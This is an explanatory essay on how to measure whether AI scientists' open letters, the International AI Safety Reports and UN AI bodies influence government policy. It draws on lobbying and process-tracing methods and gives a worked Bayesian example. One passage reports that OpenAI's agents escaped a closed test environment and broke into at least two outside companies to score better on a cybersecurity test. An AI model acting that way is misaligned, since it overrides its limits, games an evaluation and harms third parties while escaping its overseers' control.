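# Measuring whether AI scientists' consensus statements and UN engagement change policy

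## The statements and UN bodies in question

Since 2023, AI scientists have tried to influence governments in two main ways. They have signed consensus statements, which are short public texts stating a view or demand that many experts share. They have also written scientific assessments, which are long reports in which appointed experts summarise the evidence for officials, usually without recommending a policy. The United Nations now has its own scientific panel on AI and an accompanying diplomatic forum. Nobel laureates, former presidents, chief executives of AI companies and tens of thousands of members of the public have put their names to at least one of these efforts.

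It is hard to tell whether any of this changed what a government did, mainly because AI systems became far more capable in the same years and some caused serious security incidents. Governments might well have acted for those reasons alone. To make progress on the question, one needs to know what each group asked for and whom it asked.

### The two statements of 2023

The best-known early effort is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on a pause quickly. The letter drew more than 31,000 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who founded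 the Mila institute in Quebec and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, was among the signers (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*).

The letter is mostly remembered for its proposed six-month pause, but it also lists many measures for developers and policymakers to work on together, including new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research. This breadth makes the letter's influence hard to measure, because almost any AI law passed since then matches some item on the list, whether or not its drafters had seen the letter.

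A statement released two months later had the opposite problem, because it addressed no one and proposed no policy. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), leading scientists and executives signed a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at launch, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. A government could agree with the sentence without changing any policy, so no later decision could show whether governments had granted or refused the request.

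### The International AI Safety Reports

In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 30 countries agreed to support a shared scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver the report and supplied the secretariat, while he and the other writers kept control of the content.

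The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) came out in January 2025, shortly before the next summit in Paris. Ninety-six experts contributed, covering what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and which techniques exist to reduce them. They recommended no specific policies and stated that they still disagreed on questions "minor and major". Calling the report a "consensus" is therefore slightly misleading, because the experts agreed on a description of the field that includes their disagreements.

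Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February, with more than 100 contributors. They dropped topics such as bias, copyright and environmental harm and concentrated on risks that arise with the most capable systems. They framed much of the edition around what they call the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. They left governments to resolve this dilemma.

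Thirty countries nominated members to the 2025 advisory panel, including the United States, whose nominee was an official of the Department of Commerce. The 2026 panel includes the other 29 countries but not the United States, whose government has the most direct power over the leading AI companies.

### Red lines and superintelligence, autumn 2025

In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met in New York, two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The organisers use "red line" to mean a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The signers urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of Nobel or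 Turing prizes and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

Of all the statements, the Call comes closest to setting a test that governments can pass or fail on a known date, but the test is less precise than it looks. The organisers endorse no particular red line. They give examples, such as a ban on letting AI systems take nuclear launch decisions or copy themselves without human authorisation, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their suggested next steps also include a more modest goal for the end of 2026: either a General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement by ministers of willing states that opens talks on a treaty. Either would fall far short of an agreement with enforcement, so anyone who scores the Call should decide beforehand whether a resolution or statement of this kind would count.

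The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, defined as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, among the signers. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026, the date it now carries online), also listed evangelical leaders, a former US national security adviser and a retired chairman of the Joint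 Chiefs of Staff.

Only states could enforce the ban the statement demands, but the text is not addressed to any state and gives no date. The organisers' stated aim was more modest than a ban. They wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. By that standard, a long and varied list of names is already a success, even if no legislature ever takes up the matter. The number of signatures is uncertain. The statement's own site has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a separate petition, while the institute's general page of open letters has shown 134,015.

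### Economists and company employees, July 2026

On 13 July 2026 a group of economists released a statement on AI and the economy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists four organisers, led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and more than 200 initial signers, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported about 2,000 signers from the political left and right. The signers say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it towards complementing human workers.

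John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected to calling on policymakers to act before they had any idea what they were doing. Even if one rejects his wider case against steering technology, the statement's effect is hard to measure, because nearly any labour-market programme, tax change or research grant could count as an incentive, a guardrail or an institution. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who signed, took the statement as support for turning away from the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, a goal the text never mentions. Other signers might not consider the same policy a success.

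Fifteen days later, on 28 July, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked only the US government to act, by supporting joint work between countries on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The frontier means the most capable models, and automated development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The signers wanted the means to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down now. They argued that no company or country will slow down alone while its rivals continue.

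SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, all employees of companies that build frontier models. A copy of that day's list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced company endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gave a rough tally of 546 signers from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind unit. That is about 4% of the three workforces. Senior researchers were far more likely to sign than that average suggests, but 4% is still short of a consensus among the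 people who build these systems.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the world might have to pace AI development. If Washington later funds tools for pacing, the break-in will be a serious rival explanation, and it may also explain part of the signature count.

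### The UN bodies

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Panel has 40 members, selected from more than 2,600 candidates, and the United Nations (2026) lists Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as its co-chairs. The United Nations' *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) mandates one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The Panel presents its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments and others "discuss international cooperation" on AI, according to the resolution quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The Dialogue's first meeting is in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

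| Date | Text | Signers or authors | Addressee | Request | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Over 31,000 signers; organiser: Future of Life Institute | AI laboratories; governments as fallback | Stop training systems beyond GPT-4 for six months or more | Immediately |
| May 2023 | Extinction-risk statement | Over 350 at launch; organiser: Center for AI Safety | None | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | None |
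| January 2025 | First International AI Safety Report | Bengio and 95 other experts | Policymakers, as readers | None | None |
| September 2025 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Over 300 prominent people, over 90 organisations | Governments | International agreement on enforceable prohibitions | End of 2026 |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Scientists, public figures and the public; organiser: Future of Life Institute | None | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | None |
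| February 2026 | Second International AI Safety Report | Bengio and colleagues, over 100 experts | Policymakers, as readers | None | None |
| July 2026 | "We Must Act Now" | Over 200 economists and AI researchers at launch | Economists, policymakers, technology leaders | Study the economics of advanced AI; build institutions to steer it | None |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | 1,134 company employees at launch | US government | Support international work on tools for pacing AI development | None |

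### What the differences mean for measurement

When a statement makes a demand, an evaluator can check whether it was met. For example, an evaluator can check whether governments conclude an agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, then try to find out why they did or didn't. The International AI Safety Reports make no recommendations, so they can't be evaluated this way. Any effect they had should appear earlier in the policy process. For instance, a ministry might assign staff to the risk of losing control over AI systems because its officials read the relevant chapter. That would be a real effect, but much harder to document than a treaty.

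In practice, the two forms overlap. When the UN Panel launched its preliminary report, the United Nations (2026) published remarks in which Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait." The Panel's mandate would not have let its members put that in their report. If a government then moved faster, an evaluator would have to separate the effect of the science from the effect of Guterres's appeal. The red-lines organisers also hope to draw on the Panel's work, and one step they suggest is for the Panel to publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable.

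Demands with broader support seem to be less precise. Axios judged that the economists' organisers won wide agreement by keeping their text "tight and vague". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the danger from AI is extreme, complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" in "Pacing the Frontier" could mean fixing today's faulty models or preventing the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it as the reason so many people signed. Vague wording may well be the right campaign tactic, but it makes measurement harder, because success tends to be hardest to define for the statements with the most impressive lists of signatories.

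Who is speaking also matters. Academic scientists can claim some distance from the companies, though they have their own research to fund. Company employees know things that outsiders do not, and their public plea for a way to slow down is striking because their employers profit from speed. But experts told Nolan that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, and that the laboratories want the government to hold every company to the same rules at once. A firm that already wanted to slow down would gain from such rules. The employees' statement can therefore be sincere and also serve their employers' interests, and an official who acts on it may be responding to expert warning, corporate lobbying or both.

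The economists' statement also has ties to AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026) noted that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it, and one of its four organisers, Anton Korinek, was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic. The companies also want different things from government. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared the open letters of July 2026 and pointed out that Anthropic had not signed one praising open models and had published its own position three days later. A government acting on AI in August 2026 could choose among several statements signed by experts.

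Governments commissioned some of the texts. Countries agreed on the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley and then nominated its advisers, some of them serving officials. When one of those governments later quotes the report, the quotation is weak evidence that the report changed anyone's mind, because the government's interest in AI risk predates it. No government commissioned the open letters, but a milder version of this problem arises when policymakers sign them. The signers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety legislation, and Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. Both were working on binding rules before they signed, so if either proposes another, his signature will be weak evidence that the call prompted it.

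The efforts are also not independent of one another, because several of the same people took part in them. Bengio signed both 2023 texts, chaired both safety reports, signed the red-lines and superintelligence statements and co-chairs the UN Panel. Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell signed the extinction-risk, red-lines and superintelligence texts and were senior advisers on both safety reports. Acemoglu also advised on the reports and signed three of the statements. A minister who changes course after meeting Bengio has met someone who signed the statements, chaired the reports and co-chairs the UN Panel. The texts therefore can't be counted as separate expert verdicts, and it will often be impossible to say which of them influenced a policy.

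### Visibility and leverage

Visibility is the attention a statement receives, such as signatures, news stories, mentions by politicians and invitations to speak. For example, the Future of Life Institute's newsletter presented the superintelligence statement as a success, citing its signatures and coverage by the Associated Press, CNBC, the Guardian and others.

A statement or UN activity has leverage if it changes what a government decides, funds or enforces, or when it does so. Suppose the US Department of Commerce opened a programme next year on verifying how fast companies train new models, and internal memos showed that officials had shelved the idea until "Pacing the Frontier" revived it. That would be leverage, even if no newspaper reported it.

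The two are easy to confuse when politicians adopt a statement's language. In early September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called for coordinated initiatives "to pace the frontier of AI development", in a text that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted online. The wording closely follows the employees' statement from five weeks earlier. But the lawmakers addressed the AI companies, which already had the letter from their own employees, and cited the models' alarming behaviour as the reason for urgency.

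## How to tell influence from attention

Even if the state lawmakers took their phrase about pacing the frontier from the employees' letter, that would show only that they had read it. To show that the letter influenced them, a researcher would have to work out what they would have done without it.

Researchers usually answer that kind of question with a randomised trial. They can randomise small things, such as which legislators receive a message from a scientist, but they can't send a warning from Nobel laureates to half the world's governments and hide it from the rest. Evaluators therefore have to use documents, comparisons and testimony to infer what would have happened without the warning, known as the counterfactual.

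Measuring influence means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so the comparison must specify what is removed. Without an open letter, the same scientists would still brief ministers and testify to parliaments, so policy might change much less than it would without their whole campaign. An organiser deciding whether to write another letter should ask about the effect of the letter alone, while a historian asking whether scientists shaped AI policy should ask about the campaign.

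A statement can also affect when a policy is adopted. Suppose a ministry orders safety tests in April, soon after scientists publish a statement calling for them. If an incident in June would have forced the order anyway, the statement only brought it forward by two months. If the ministry would have ordered the tests in April regardless, the statement had no influence, even if the minister read it, agreed with it and quoted it in parliament.

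Researchers who study environmental campaigning have faced the same problem for decades. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, count a campaigning group as influential only if it deliberately passes on information and this changes how negotiators behave. Andresen and Gulbrandsen, who study green groups and climate agreements, complain that researchers have often confused influence with a group's access, activities or resources. However, the working paper *Public pressure versus lobbying* concludes that advocacy groups affect climate negotiations most when they mobilise public pressure together with the media. News coverage can therefore be a step towards influence, but an evaluator also has to find the later steps.

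### What officials do with expert advice

Carol Weiss, an American sociologist, distinguished several ways officials use research. *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (National Research Council, 2012) sets out her scheme along with later additions. Instrumental use means applying a finding directly to a decision, as when a ministry sets its threshold for mandatory testing at the figure an expert panel proposed. Conceptual use means that research changes how officials understand a problem, as when they come to see AI agents as a security risk and not only a consumer product. Symbolic use means citing research to justify a decision already made, or commissioning it to look diligent or gain time.

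Weiss thought direct use was rare, and wrote that it takes "an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". In a 1977 article, Weiss argued that officials use research mostly to orient themselves to a problem. The Council's figures show that programmes backed by evidence made up less than 0.2% of US non-military discretionary spending in the 2011 fiscal year. If Weiss was right, we should expect to trace few laws to a single statement or report, even if scientists have a good deal of influence.

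Some uses of research leave no citation. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) gives the example of a school district that adopts a curriculum without knowing that research supports it. Similarly, a government might copy another country's rule on AI testing without knowing that the original drafters relied on the *International AI Safety Report*.

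Symbolic use has the opposite problem because it produces many citations but little change. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text, and agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject. Love's explanation is that agencies wanted a record that would stand up in court. Measuring influence by counting citations would have credited many commenters whose requests the agencies rejected.

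Officials can also cite science as a reason to wait. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels have long used calls for "evidence-based" policy to delay regulation. They grant that the people who now ask for evidence on AI are a varied group, and presumably many of them are sincere. The safety reports are still easy to use in this way because they leave the evidence dilemma open, so ministers can quote the same page to justify either acting or waiting.

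Symbolic use can have some value. The National Research Council points out that when one side argues from evidence, its opponents find the evidence harder to ignore, and over time the dispute may come to depend more on it. The Council also warns that Weiss's categories are hard to apply to real cases. The boundaries between them are unclear, and researchers cannot observe an official's reasoning, which the official probably couldn't fully explain either. The categories are useful mainly as a reminder of what to look for.

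### Scientists as an epistemic community

In his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy project.

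In Haas's account, such a network gains influence when governments face a technical problem they do not understand and ask for advice. The experts explain what causes what, and officials use this explanation to work out where their country's interests lie. If members of the network then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can last after the original uncertainty has passed. The special issue applies this account to the ozone layer, whaling, food aid and nuclear arms control, among other cases.

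The tens of thousands of people who signed the pause letter are not an epistemic community in this sense. The experts behind the first safety report aren't clearly one either, since they said they disagreed about major questions. A smaller circle of scientists, who have signed several of the statements and also advise governments, comes closer. An evaluator would have to check whether they share causal beliefs, which Haas suggests doing through early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches and interviews. Haas also suggests looking for names that recur on delegation lists and among the drafters of background papers.

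Haas asks researchers to identify the expert community, trace its members' activities, show that they influenced decision makers at particular times, and explore other explanations for what those decision makers did. A thorough study would compare countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and the periods before and after they became active. Haas also asks researchers to identify credible alternatives that the experts' influence ruled out. This requirement deserves more attention than it gets. If officials were considering a policy and dropped it because of what scientists told them, the dropped policy is about the best evidence anyone can get of what they would have done otherwise.

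Haas also expects crises and failed policies to send officials looking for new information, which makes it harder to treat AI incidents as rival explanations. An incident might cause a new rule by itself, or it might prompt a ministry to consult the scientists, whose advice then determines what the rule contains. In the second case the rule needed both, so it is better to ask what the ministry would have done after the same incident with no scientists to consult than to ask which of the two deserves the credit.

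The literature is a poor guide to how often such communities succeed. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most of the research had kept to groups of scientists and examined single cases. Case studies of experts who prevailed give little indication of how many tried. Haas's volume also gives a reason for caution about AI policy, which is politically contested in 2026. In John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict.

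### Three measures from lobbying research

Political scientists who study lobbyists have tried harder than most to measure influence. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews their three main methods, each of which can also be used to measure scientists' influence.

The simplest method is to ask people who has influence. A survey can ask the groups themselves, their rivals or informed observers, and their answers should in principle cover every channel, including private ones. But this measures a reputation for influence, which may be wrong. In EU trade policy, campaigning groups and business lobbyists each complain about the other's power. Observers tend to repeat accepted beliefs and generalise from famous cases. This is a serious weakness for AI, because anyone asked to name an influential AI scientist will probably name a famous one, and the survey would again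 measure visibility instead of influence.

In preference attainment, the researcher does not rely on opinions but compares the policy that emerged with the policy a group wanted, and treats a close match as a sign of influence. Any effective lobbying should show up in the outcome, so the method can detect influence that no document records. Researchers can also apply it to many decisions at once. But a match may have other causes, and a broad request, like the pause letter's, makes accidental matches more likely. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the same caution about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own benefit: a rule that suits one group does not by itself prove that the group captured the regulator.

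Extreme requests produce the opposite error. One version of the method compares actors in pairs and gives a point to the one whose position was closer to the final decision. When two researchers applied it to the negotiations over the 1992 climate convention, the United States scored much lower on influence than the EU or Japan, and only slightly higher than the oil-exporting countries. Dür suggests this is because actors with extreme positions score poorly even if they pulled the outcome a long way towards those positions. Those who call for a ban on superintelligence would score poorly for the same reason.

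It helps to measure how far a government's position moves toward what a group wants. Dür describes how Schneider and Baltz did this for 15 European Commission proposals. They took the distance between a group's ideal policy and a ministry's first position, and subtracted the distance between that ideal and the final national position. Suppose a scale runs from 0, for no regulation, to 10, for a ban. If a government moves from 2 to 4, its distance from campaigners who want 10 shrinks from 8 to 6, so the campaigners score 2 even though the government is still far from a ban. The campaigners may not have caused the shift, because an incident could have moved the government just as far. And if the ministry had already taken their views into account in its first position, the score would be too low.

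The result also depends on what the outcome is compared with. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) reports that judgments of success differ according to whether researchers consider the reversion point (what happens if no new policy passes). For example, a weak reporting law looks like failure compared with a demand for a licensing regime, but like progress compared with no law.

Process tracing, the method scholars of EU lobbying use most often, reconstructs the causal chain within one case. The researcher asks what the group wanted, whom it approached, how those people responded and what ended up in the policy. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, which credited the group with helping to pass the Single European Act. Cowles relied on the group's access to leaders, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing.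 That evidence may not be enough to show influence, because all three could be present if the leaders had wanted a single market anyway.

Dür sees several difficulties with the method. Lobbying behind closed doors leaves gaps in the chain, and a strict researcher may treat a missing document as proof that nothing happened. Interviewees misremember or exaggerate. Researchers also have no agreed standard for how much influence is a lot. An oil shipping forum blocked a European compensation fund and moved the issue to the international level, as it wanted, yet the scholar who studied the forum called its influence modest because it affected only "technical questions". Much AI regulation consists of technical questions, so the same dispute is likely to arise there.

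Dür concludes that researchers tend to underestimate influence when they trace processes and overestimate it when they measure preference attainment. The natural remedy is to use both methods, though Dür admits that this takes more work per case and gives no rule for what to do when the methods disagree. For AI statements, it seems sensible to use preference attainment first, to find policies that match a fairly specific request, and then trace how those few policies came about.

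Evaluators disagree about whether process tracing should be guided by the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the intervention. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a short guide from the International Institute for Environment and Development, states that process tracing can show how a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate an intervention's net effect. *Clearing the fog* (Befani, 2016) goes further and says that net-effect analysis cannot capture the complexity of policy change, so evaluators should ask whether a clearly defined process took place. Befani is surely right that nobody can say what percentage of a law is due to a letter. But if evaluators drop the counterfactual, they will credit a statement with influence because a minister read, admired and quoted it, even when the decision was coming anyway. Evaluators can avoid both problems by asking whether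 the decision, or its date, would have been different without the statement, and estimating how likely that is.

### Four tests for one case

Process tracing means working out what each explanation predicts, then looking for evidence on which the predictions differ. Suppose scientists publish a statement asking governments to make AI companies report serious incidents, and four months later a legislature passes a bill containing such a duty. Methodologists distinguish four kinds of test for the claim that the statement led the legislature to include the duty.

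A **straw in the wind** is evidence that makes the claim slightly more or less plausible. For example, a speech in which the bill's sponsor quotes the statement is only slight evidence of influence, because sponsors quote whatever helps them.

The claim that the statement put the duty into the bill must pass a **hoop test**, which can rule the claim out but cannot prove it. If the claim is true, someone involved in the drafting must have known of the request before the text was fixed. If the duty appears in a draft from before the statement was public, and the drafters had seen no advance copy, the claim is ruled out. If the duty first appears later, the claim remains possible, but so do several other explanations.

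A **smoking gun** is evidence that strongly supports the claim if found but barely weakens it if absent. An example would be a dated memo in which a committee's staff propose the duty and cite the statement as their reason. Staff seldom write such memos, so the claim could easily be true without one.

**Doubly decisive** evidence supports one explanation and eliminates the rest. An evaluator might obtain the complete drafting file and find that the committee had discussed a recent incident, decided against a reporting duty, and reversed itself only after reading the statement. If the complete file contained nothing of the kind, the claim that the statement influenced the decision would be very doubtful. Such evidence is rare, so researchers more often have to combine several weaker tests.

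The same clue can belong under different headings depending on what we know about the setting. A quotation would be stronger evidence of influence in a parliament whose members hardly ever mention scientists. Evidence that is consistent with a claim can also count against it. If a bill's sponsor mentions the statement once and an incident in every speech, the single mention is consistent with the statement having mattered. But the speeches as a whole are what we would expect if the incident had driven the bill.

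### A worked example with invented numbers

Political scientists have recently begun to attach explicit probabilities to such tests, as *Process tracing for program evaluation* notes. All the numbers below are invented to show how the reasoning works.

Before looking at any evidence, an evaluator gives the statement a 20% chance of having mattered to the bill. In other words, among 100 bills like this one, the statement would have made a difference to 20. The evaluator then finds that the bill quotes the statement. She expects a quotation in 80% of the bills where the statement mattered, which is 16 of the 20. But she also expects one in 50% of the bills where it didn't, which is 40 of the other 80. So 56 of the 100 bills contain a quotation, and the statement mattered in 16 of them, or about 29%. By Bayes' theorem, the general rule for such updates:

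(0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 0.16 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 0.29

Suppose she instead finds a drafting record in which staff credit the statement for the provision. She expects such a record in 60% of cases where the statement mattered and 5% of cases where it did not, perhaps because staff sometimes credit a statement out of politeness. She would then expect to find one for 12 of the 20 bills where the statement mattered and 4 of the 80 where it did not, so the chance that the statement mattered rises from 20% to 12 in 16, or 75%.

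| Evidence (all numbers invented) | Expected if the statement mattered | Expected if it did not | Chance that it mattered if the evidence turns up | Chance if a full search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill quotes the statement | 80% | 50% | 29% | 9% |
| Drafters knew of the statement before they fixed the text | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| A drafting record credits the statement | 60% | 5% | 75% | 10% |

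A drafting record is much stronger evidence that the statement influenced policy than a quotation is, even though a quotation is more likely to exist if it did. The strength of evidence depends on how much more likely we are to see it when the claim is true than when it is false. That ratio is 12 for the record and 1.6 for the quotation. The middle row is a hoop test, so failing it nearly rules out the claim, while passing it adds little support.

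Finding both the quotation and the record would raise the chance to about 83% if the two are independent. If the sponsor copied the quotation from the staff's memo, it adds almost no evidence beyond the record.

The last column assumes that the evaluator has seen all the drafting files, but governments publish few of them. If she can see only one in six, her chance of finding a record falls to 10% where the statement mattered and to under 1% where it didn't. An empty search then lowers the probability that the statement mattered only from 20% to about 18%. This calculation quantifies Dür's complaint that researchers mistake missing proof for proof that nothing happened.

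A sceptic can reject the inputs. If the starting chance is 5%, the drafting record raises the probability of the claim to only 39%. If the starting chance stays at 20% but staff give undeserved credit in 20% of cases, the result is 43%. The calculation cannot establish which inputs are right, but it makes clear which ones the two sides disagree about.

### Why AI statements are hard cases

Statements and policies often share a cause. When an AI agent breaks into a company's network, scientists may organise a letter while legislators schedule a hearing, and any bill will then come after the letter even if no legislator read the letter. Organisers also time statements to coincide with summits and UN meetings, so a government decision may come soon after a statement without being influenced by it. A provision that the shared cause does not explain is better evidence of influence than timing.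 For example, a break-in gives legislators a reason to write rules on network security. If the statement also asked for legal protection for whistleblowers and the bill includes it, that clause is better evidence of the statement's influence than the rest of the bill.

Researchers can also compare governments that saw the same incident but had different amounts of contact with the scientists. But scientists go where officials already listen. A government that invites Bengio to brief its cabinet was probably already more worried about AI than one that doesn't.

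A harder problem is that the same people can use several channels of influence. Dür lists four: lobbying officials directly, working on public opinion, affecting who gets chosen to make decisions, and structural power, such as a firm's power to invest elsewhere. Scientists who sign a letter may also brief a minister and nominate a colleague for an advisory panel, and company employees who sign work for firms that have structural power. If the minister then acts, the letter and the briefing might each have been enough on its own. An evaluator who checks separately whether each channel was necessary could therefore find no influence anywhere, even though the government would have done nothing without the scientists.

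It is therefore best to ask first whether everything the whole group did, taken together, made a difference. After that, it is worth trying to separate the channels using details that differ between them, such as a phrase that occurs in only one text or an official who attended the briefing but had never seen the letter. Because of the overlap, a minister's recollection, a scientist's recollection and an adviser's note may also all go back to one conversation, in which case they amount to almost one piece of evidence.

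Some of the most important effects don't appear in enacted laws. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, so a count of enacted laws would give the bill's supporters a zero. If industry lobbyists persuade a committee to cut half of a bill and scientists' warnings save the other half, the scientists had influence even though the final text is weaker than the first draft. Dür makes the same point about any group that prevents a worse outcome. Studies that start from a list of official proposals also miss ideas that lobbyists blocked before anyone formally proposed them. An evaluator needs drafts, amendments and abandoned plans to detect such effects.

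A statement may also backfire, so evaluators should allow for a negative effect. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt observe in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that an early success can mobilise the opposition and make later change harder.

Teles and Schmitt also warn against treating a campaign's success as proof of its skill. American campaigners for health care reform and for limits on carbon emissions ran similar, well-funded efforts for years. Congress passed the health bill in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor, and the two think the difference may have been mainly luck. They add that when a law passes, many groups claim to have been the decisive force behind it.

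Most claims about the influence of AI statements come from the people who organised or signed them. Dür notes that lobbyists exaggerate their influence to impress members, or play it down to avoid provoking rivals, and that officials insist nobody influences them. A scientist's account of a meeting with a minister is useful for establishing what was said and when, but it is poor evidence of what the minister would have done without the meeting.

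Advocates can evaluate themselves more carefully than this. In January 2013, evaluators used process tracing to assess an Oxfam-supported campaign for free universal health care in Ghana, and Oxfam published the result as an *Effectiveness Review*. *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) uses the same campaign to show how explicit criteria for collecting evidence and explicit levels of confidence can reduce confirmation bias. The organisers of an AI statement could do something similar by writing down, before any government responds, what they expect to find if the statement works and if it doesn't.

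### Slow influence

Supporters of the scientists can reasonably object that all these tests favour quick and traceable effects, while the influence that matters is slow. Weiss believed that ideas from research seep into officials' thinking over a long period and change which options they consider. Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that a community of American experts played a key role in creating the shared understanding that nuclear arms control rests on. Leaders had no past nuclear war to learn from, so their expectations depended on the experts' theories and models. Governments that worry about losing control of advanced AI are in a similar position.

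Long delays are normal in other fields too. Teles and Schmitt point out that the US health reform of 2010 followed decades of work and a conspicuous failure in the early 1990s. Campaigners for the Equal Rights Amendment never got it into the US Constitution, but their effort led to court decisions that achieved much of what they wanted. An evaluator reporting three years into each campaign would have recorded both as failures. Teles and Schmitt conclude that evaluating advocacy is a craft that depends on trained judgment, and that funders should judge organisations over long periods rather than score single campaigns. Another article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a continuing debate over whether, when and how to evaluate advocacy groups.

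Slow influence is probably real, and most studies would miss it. But those who claim it should still say what they expect to see. Otherwise an advocate could credit any AI law passed in 2035 to a letter from 2023, and no evidence could count against the claim. If scientists are changing how officials think, there should be signs well before a law passes. Officials who worked with the scientists should adopt the new concept earlier than similar colleagues who did not. The concept should appear in risk registers, job descriptions and research plans, where it affects what people do, as well as in speeches. Options that officials once refused to discuss should start to appear in their papers, even if they are then rejected. And officials should keep using the concept after the minister who liked it leaves. If none of this has happened after, say, five years, it is less likely that the statement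 is working slowly.

Anyone who argues that influence works slowly should also say in which direction they expect it to push policy. Weiss warned that ideas often reach officials in a partial, oversimplified or wrong form, and that the result may resemble "endarkenment". For example, a government could conclude from the 2023 extinction-risk statement that AI is as consequential as nuclear weapons, and decide to build the most powerful system first. The signers would then have had a deep conceptual influence, but with a result that appalled them.

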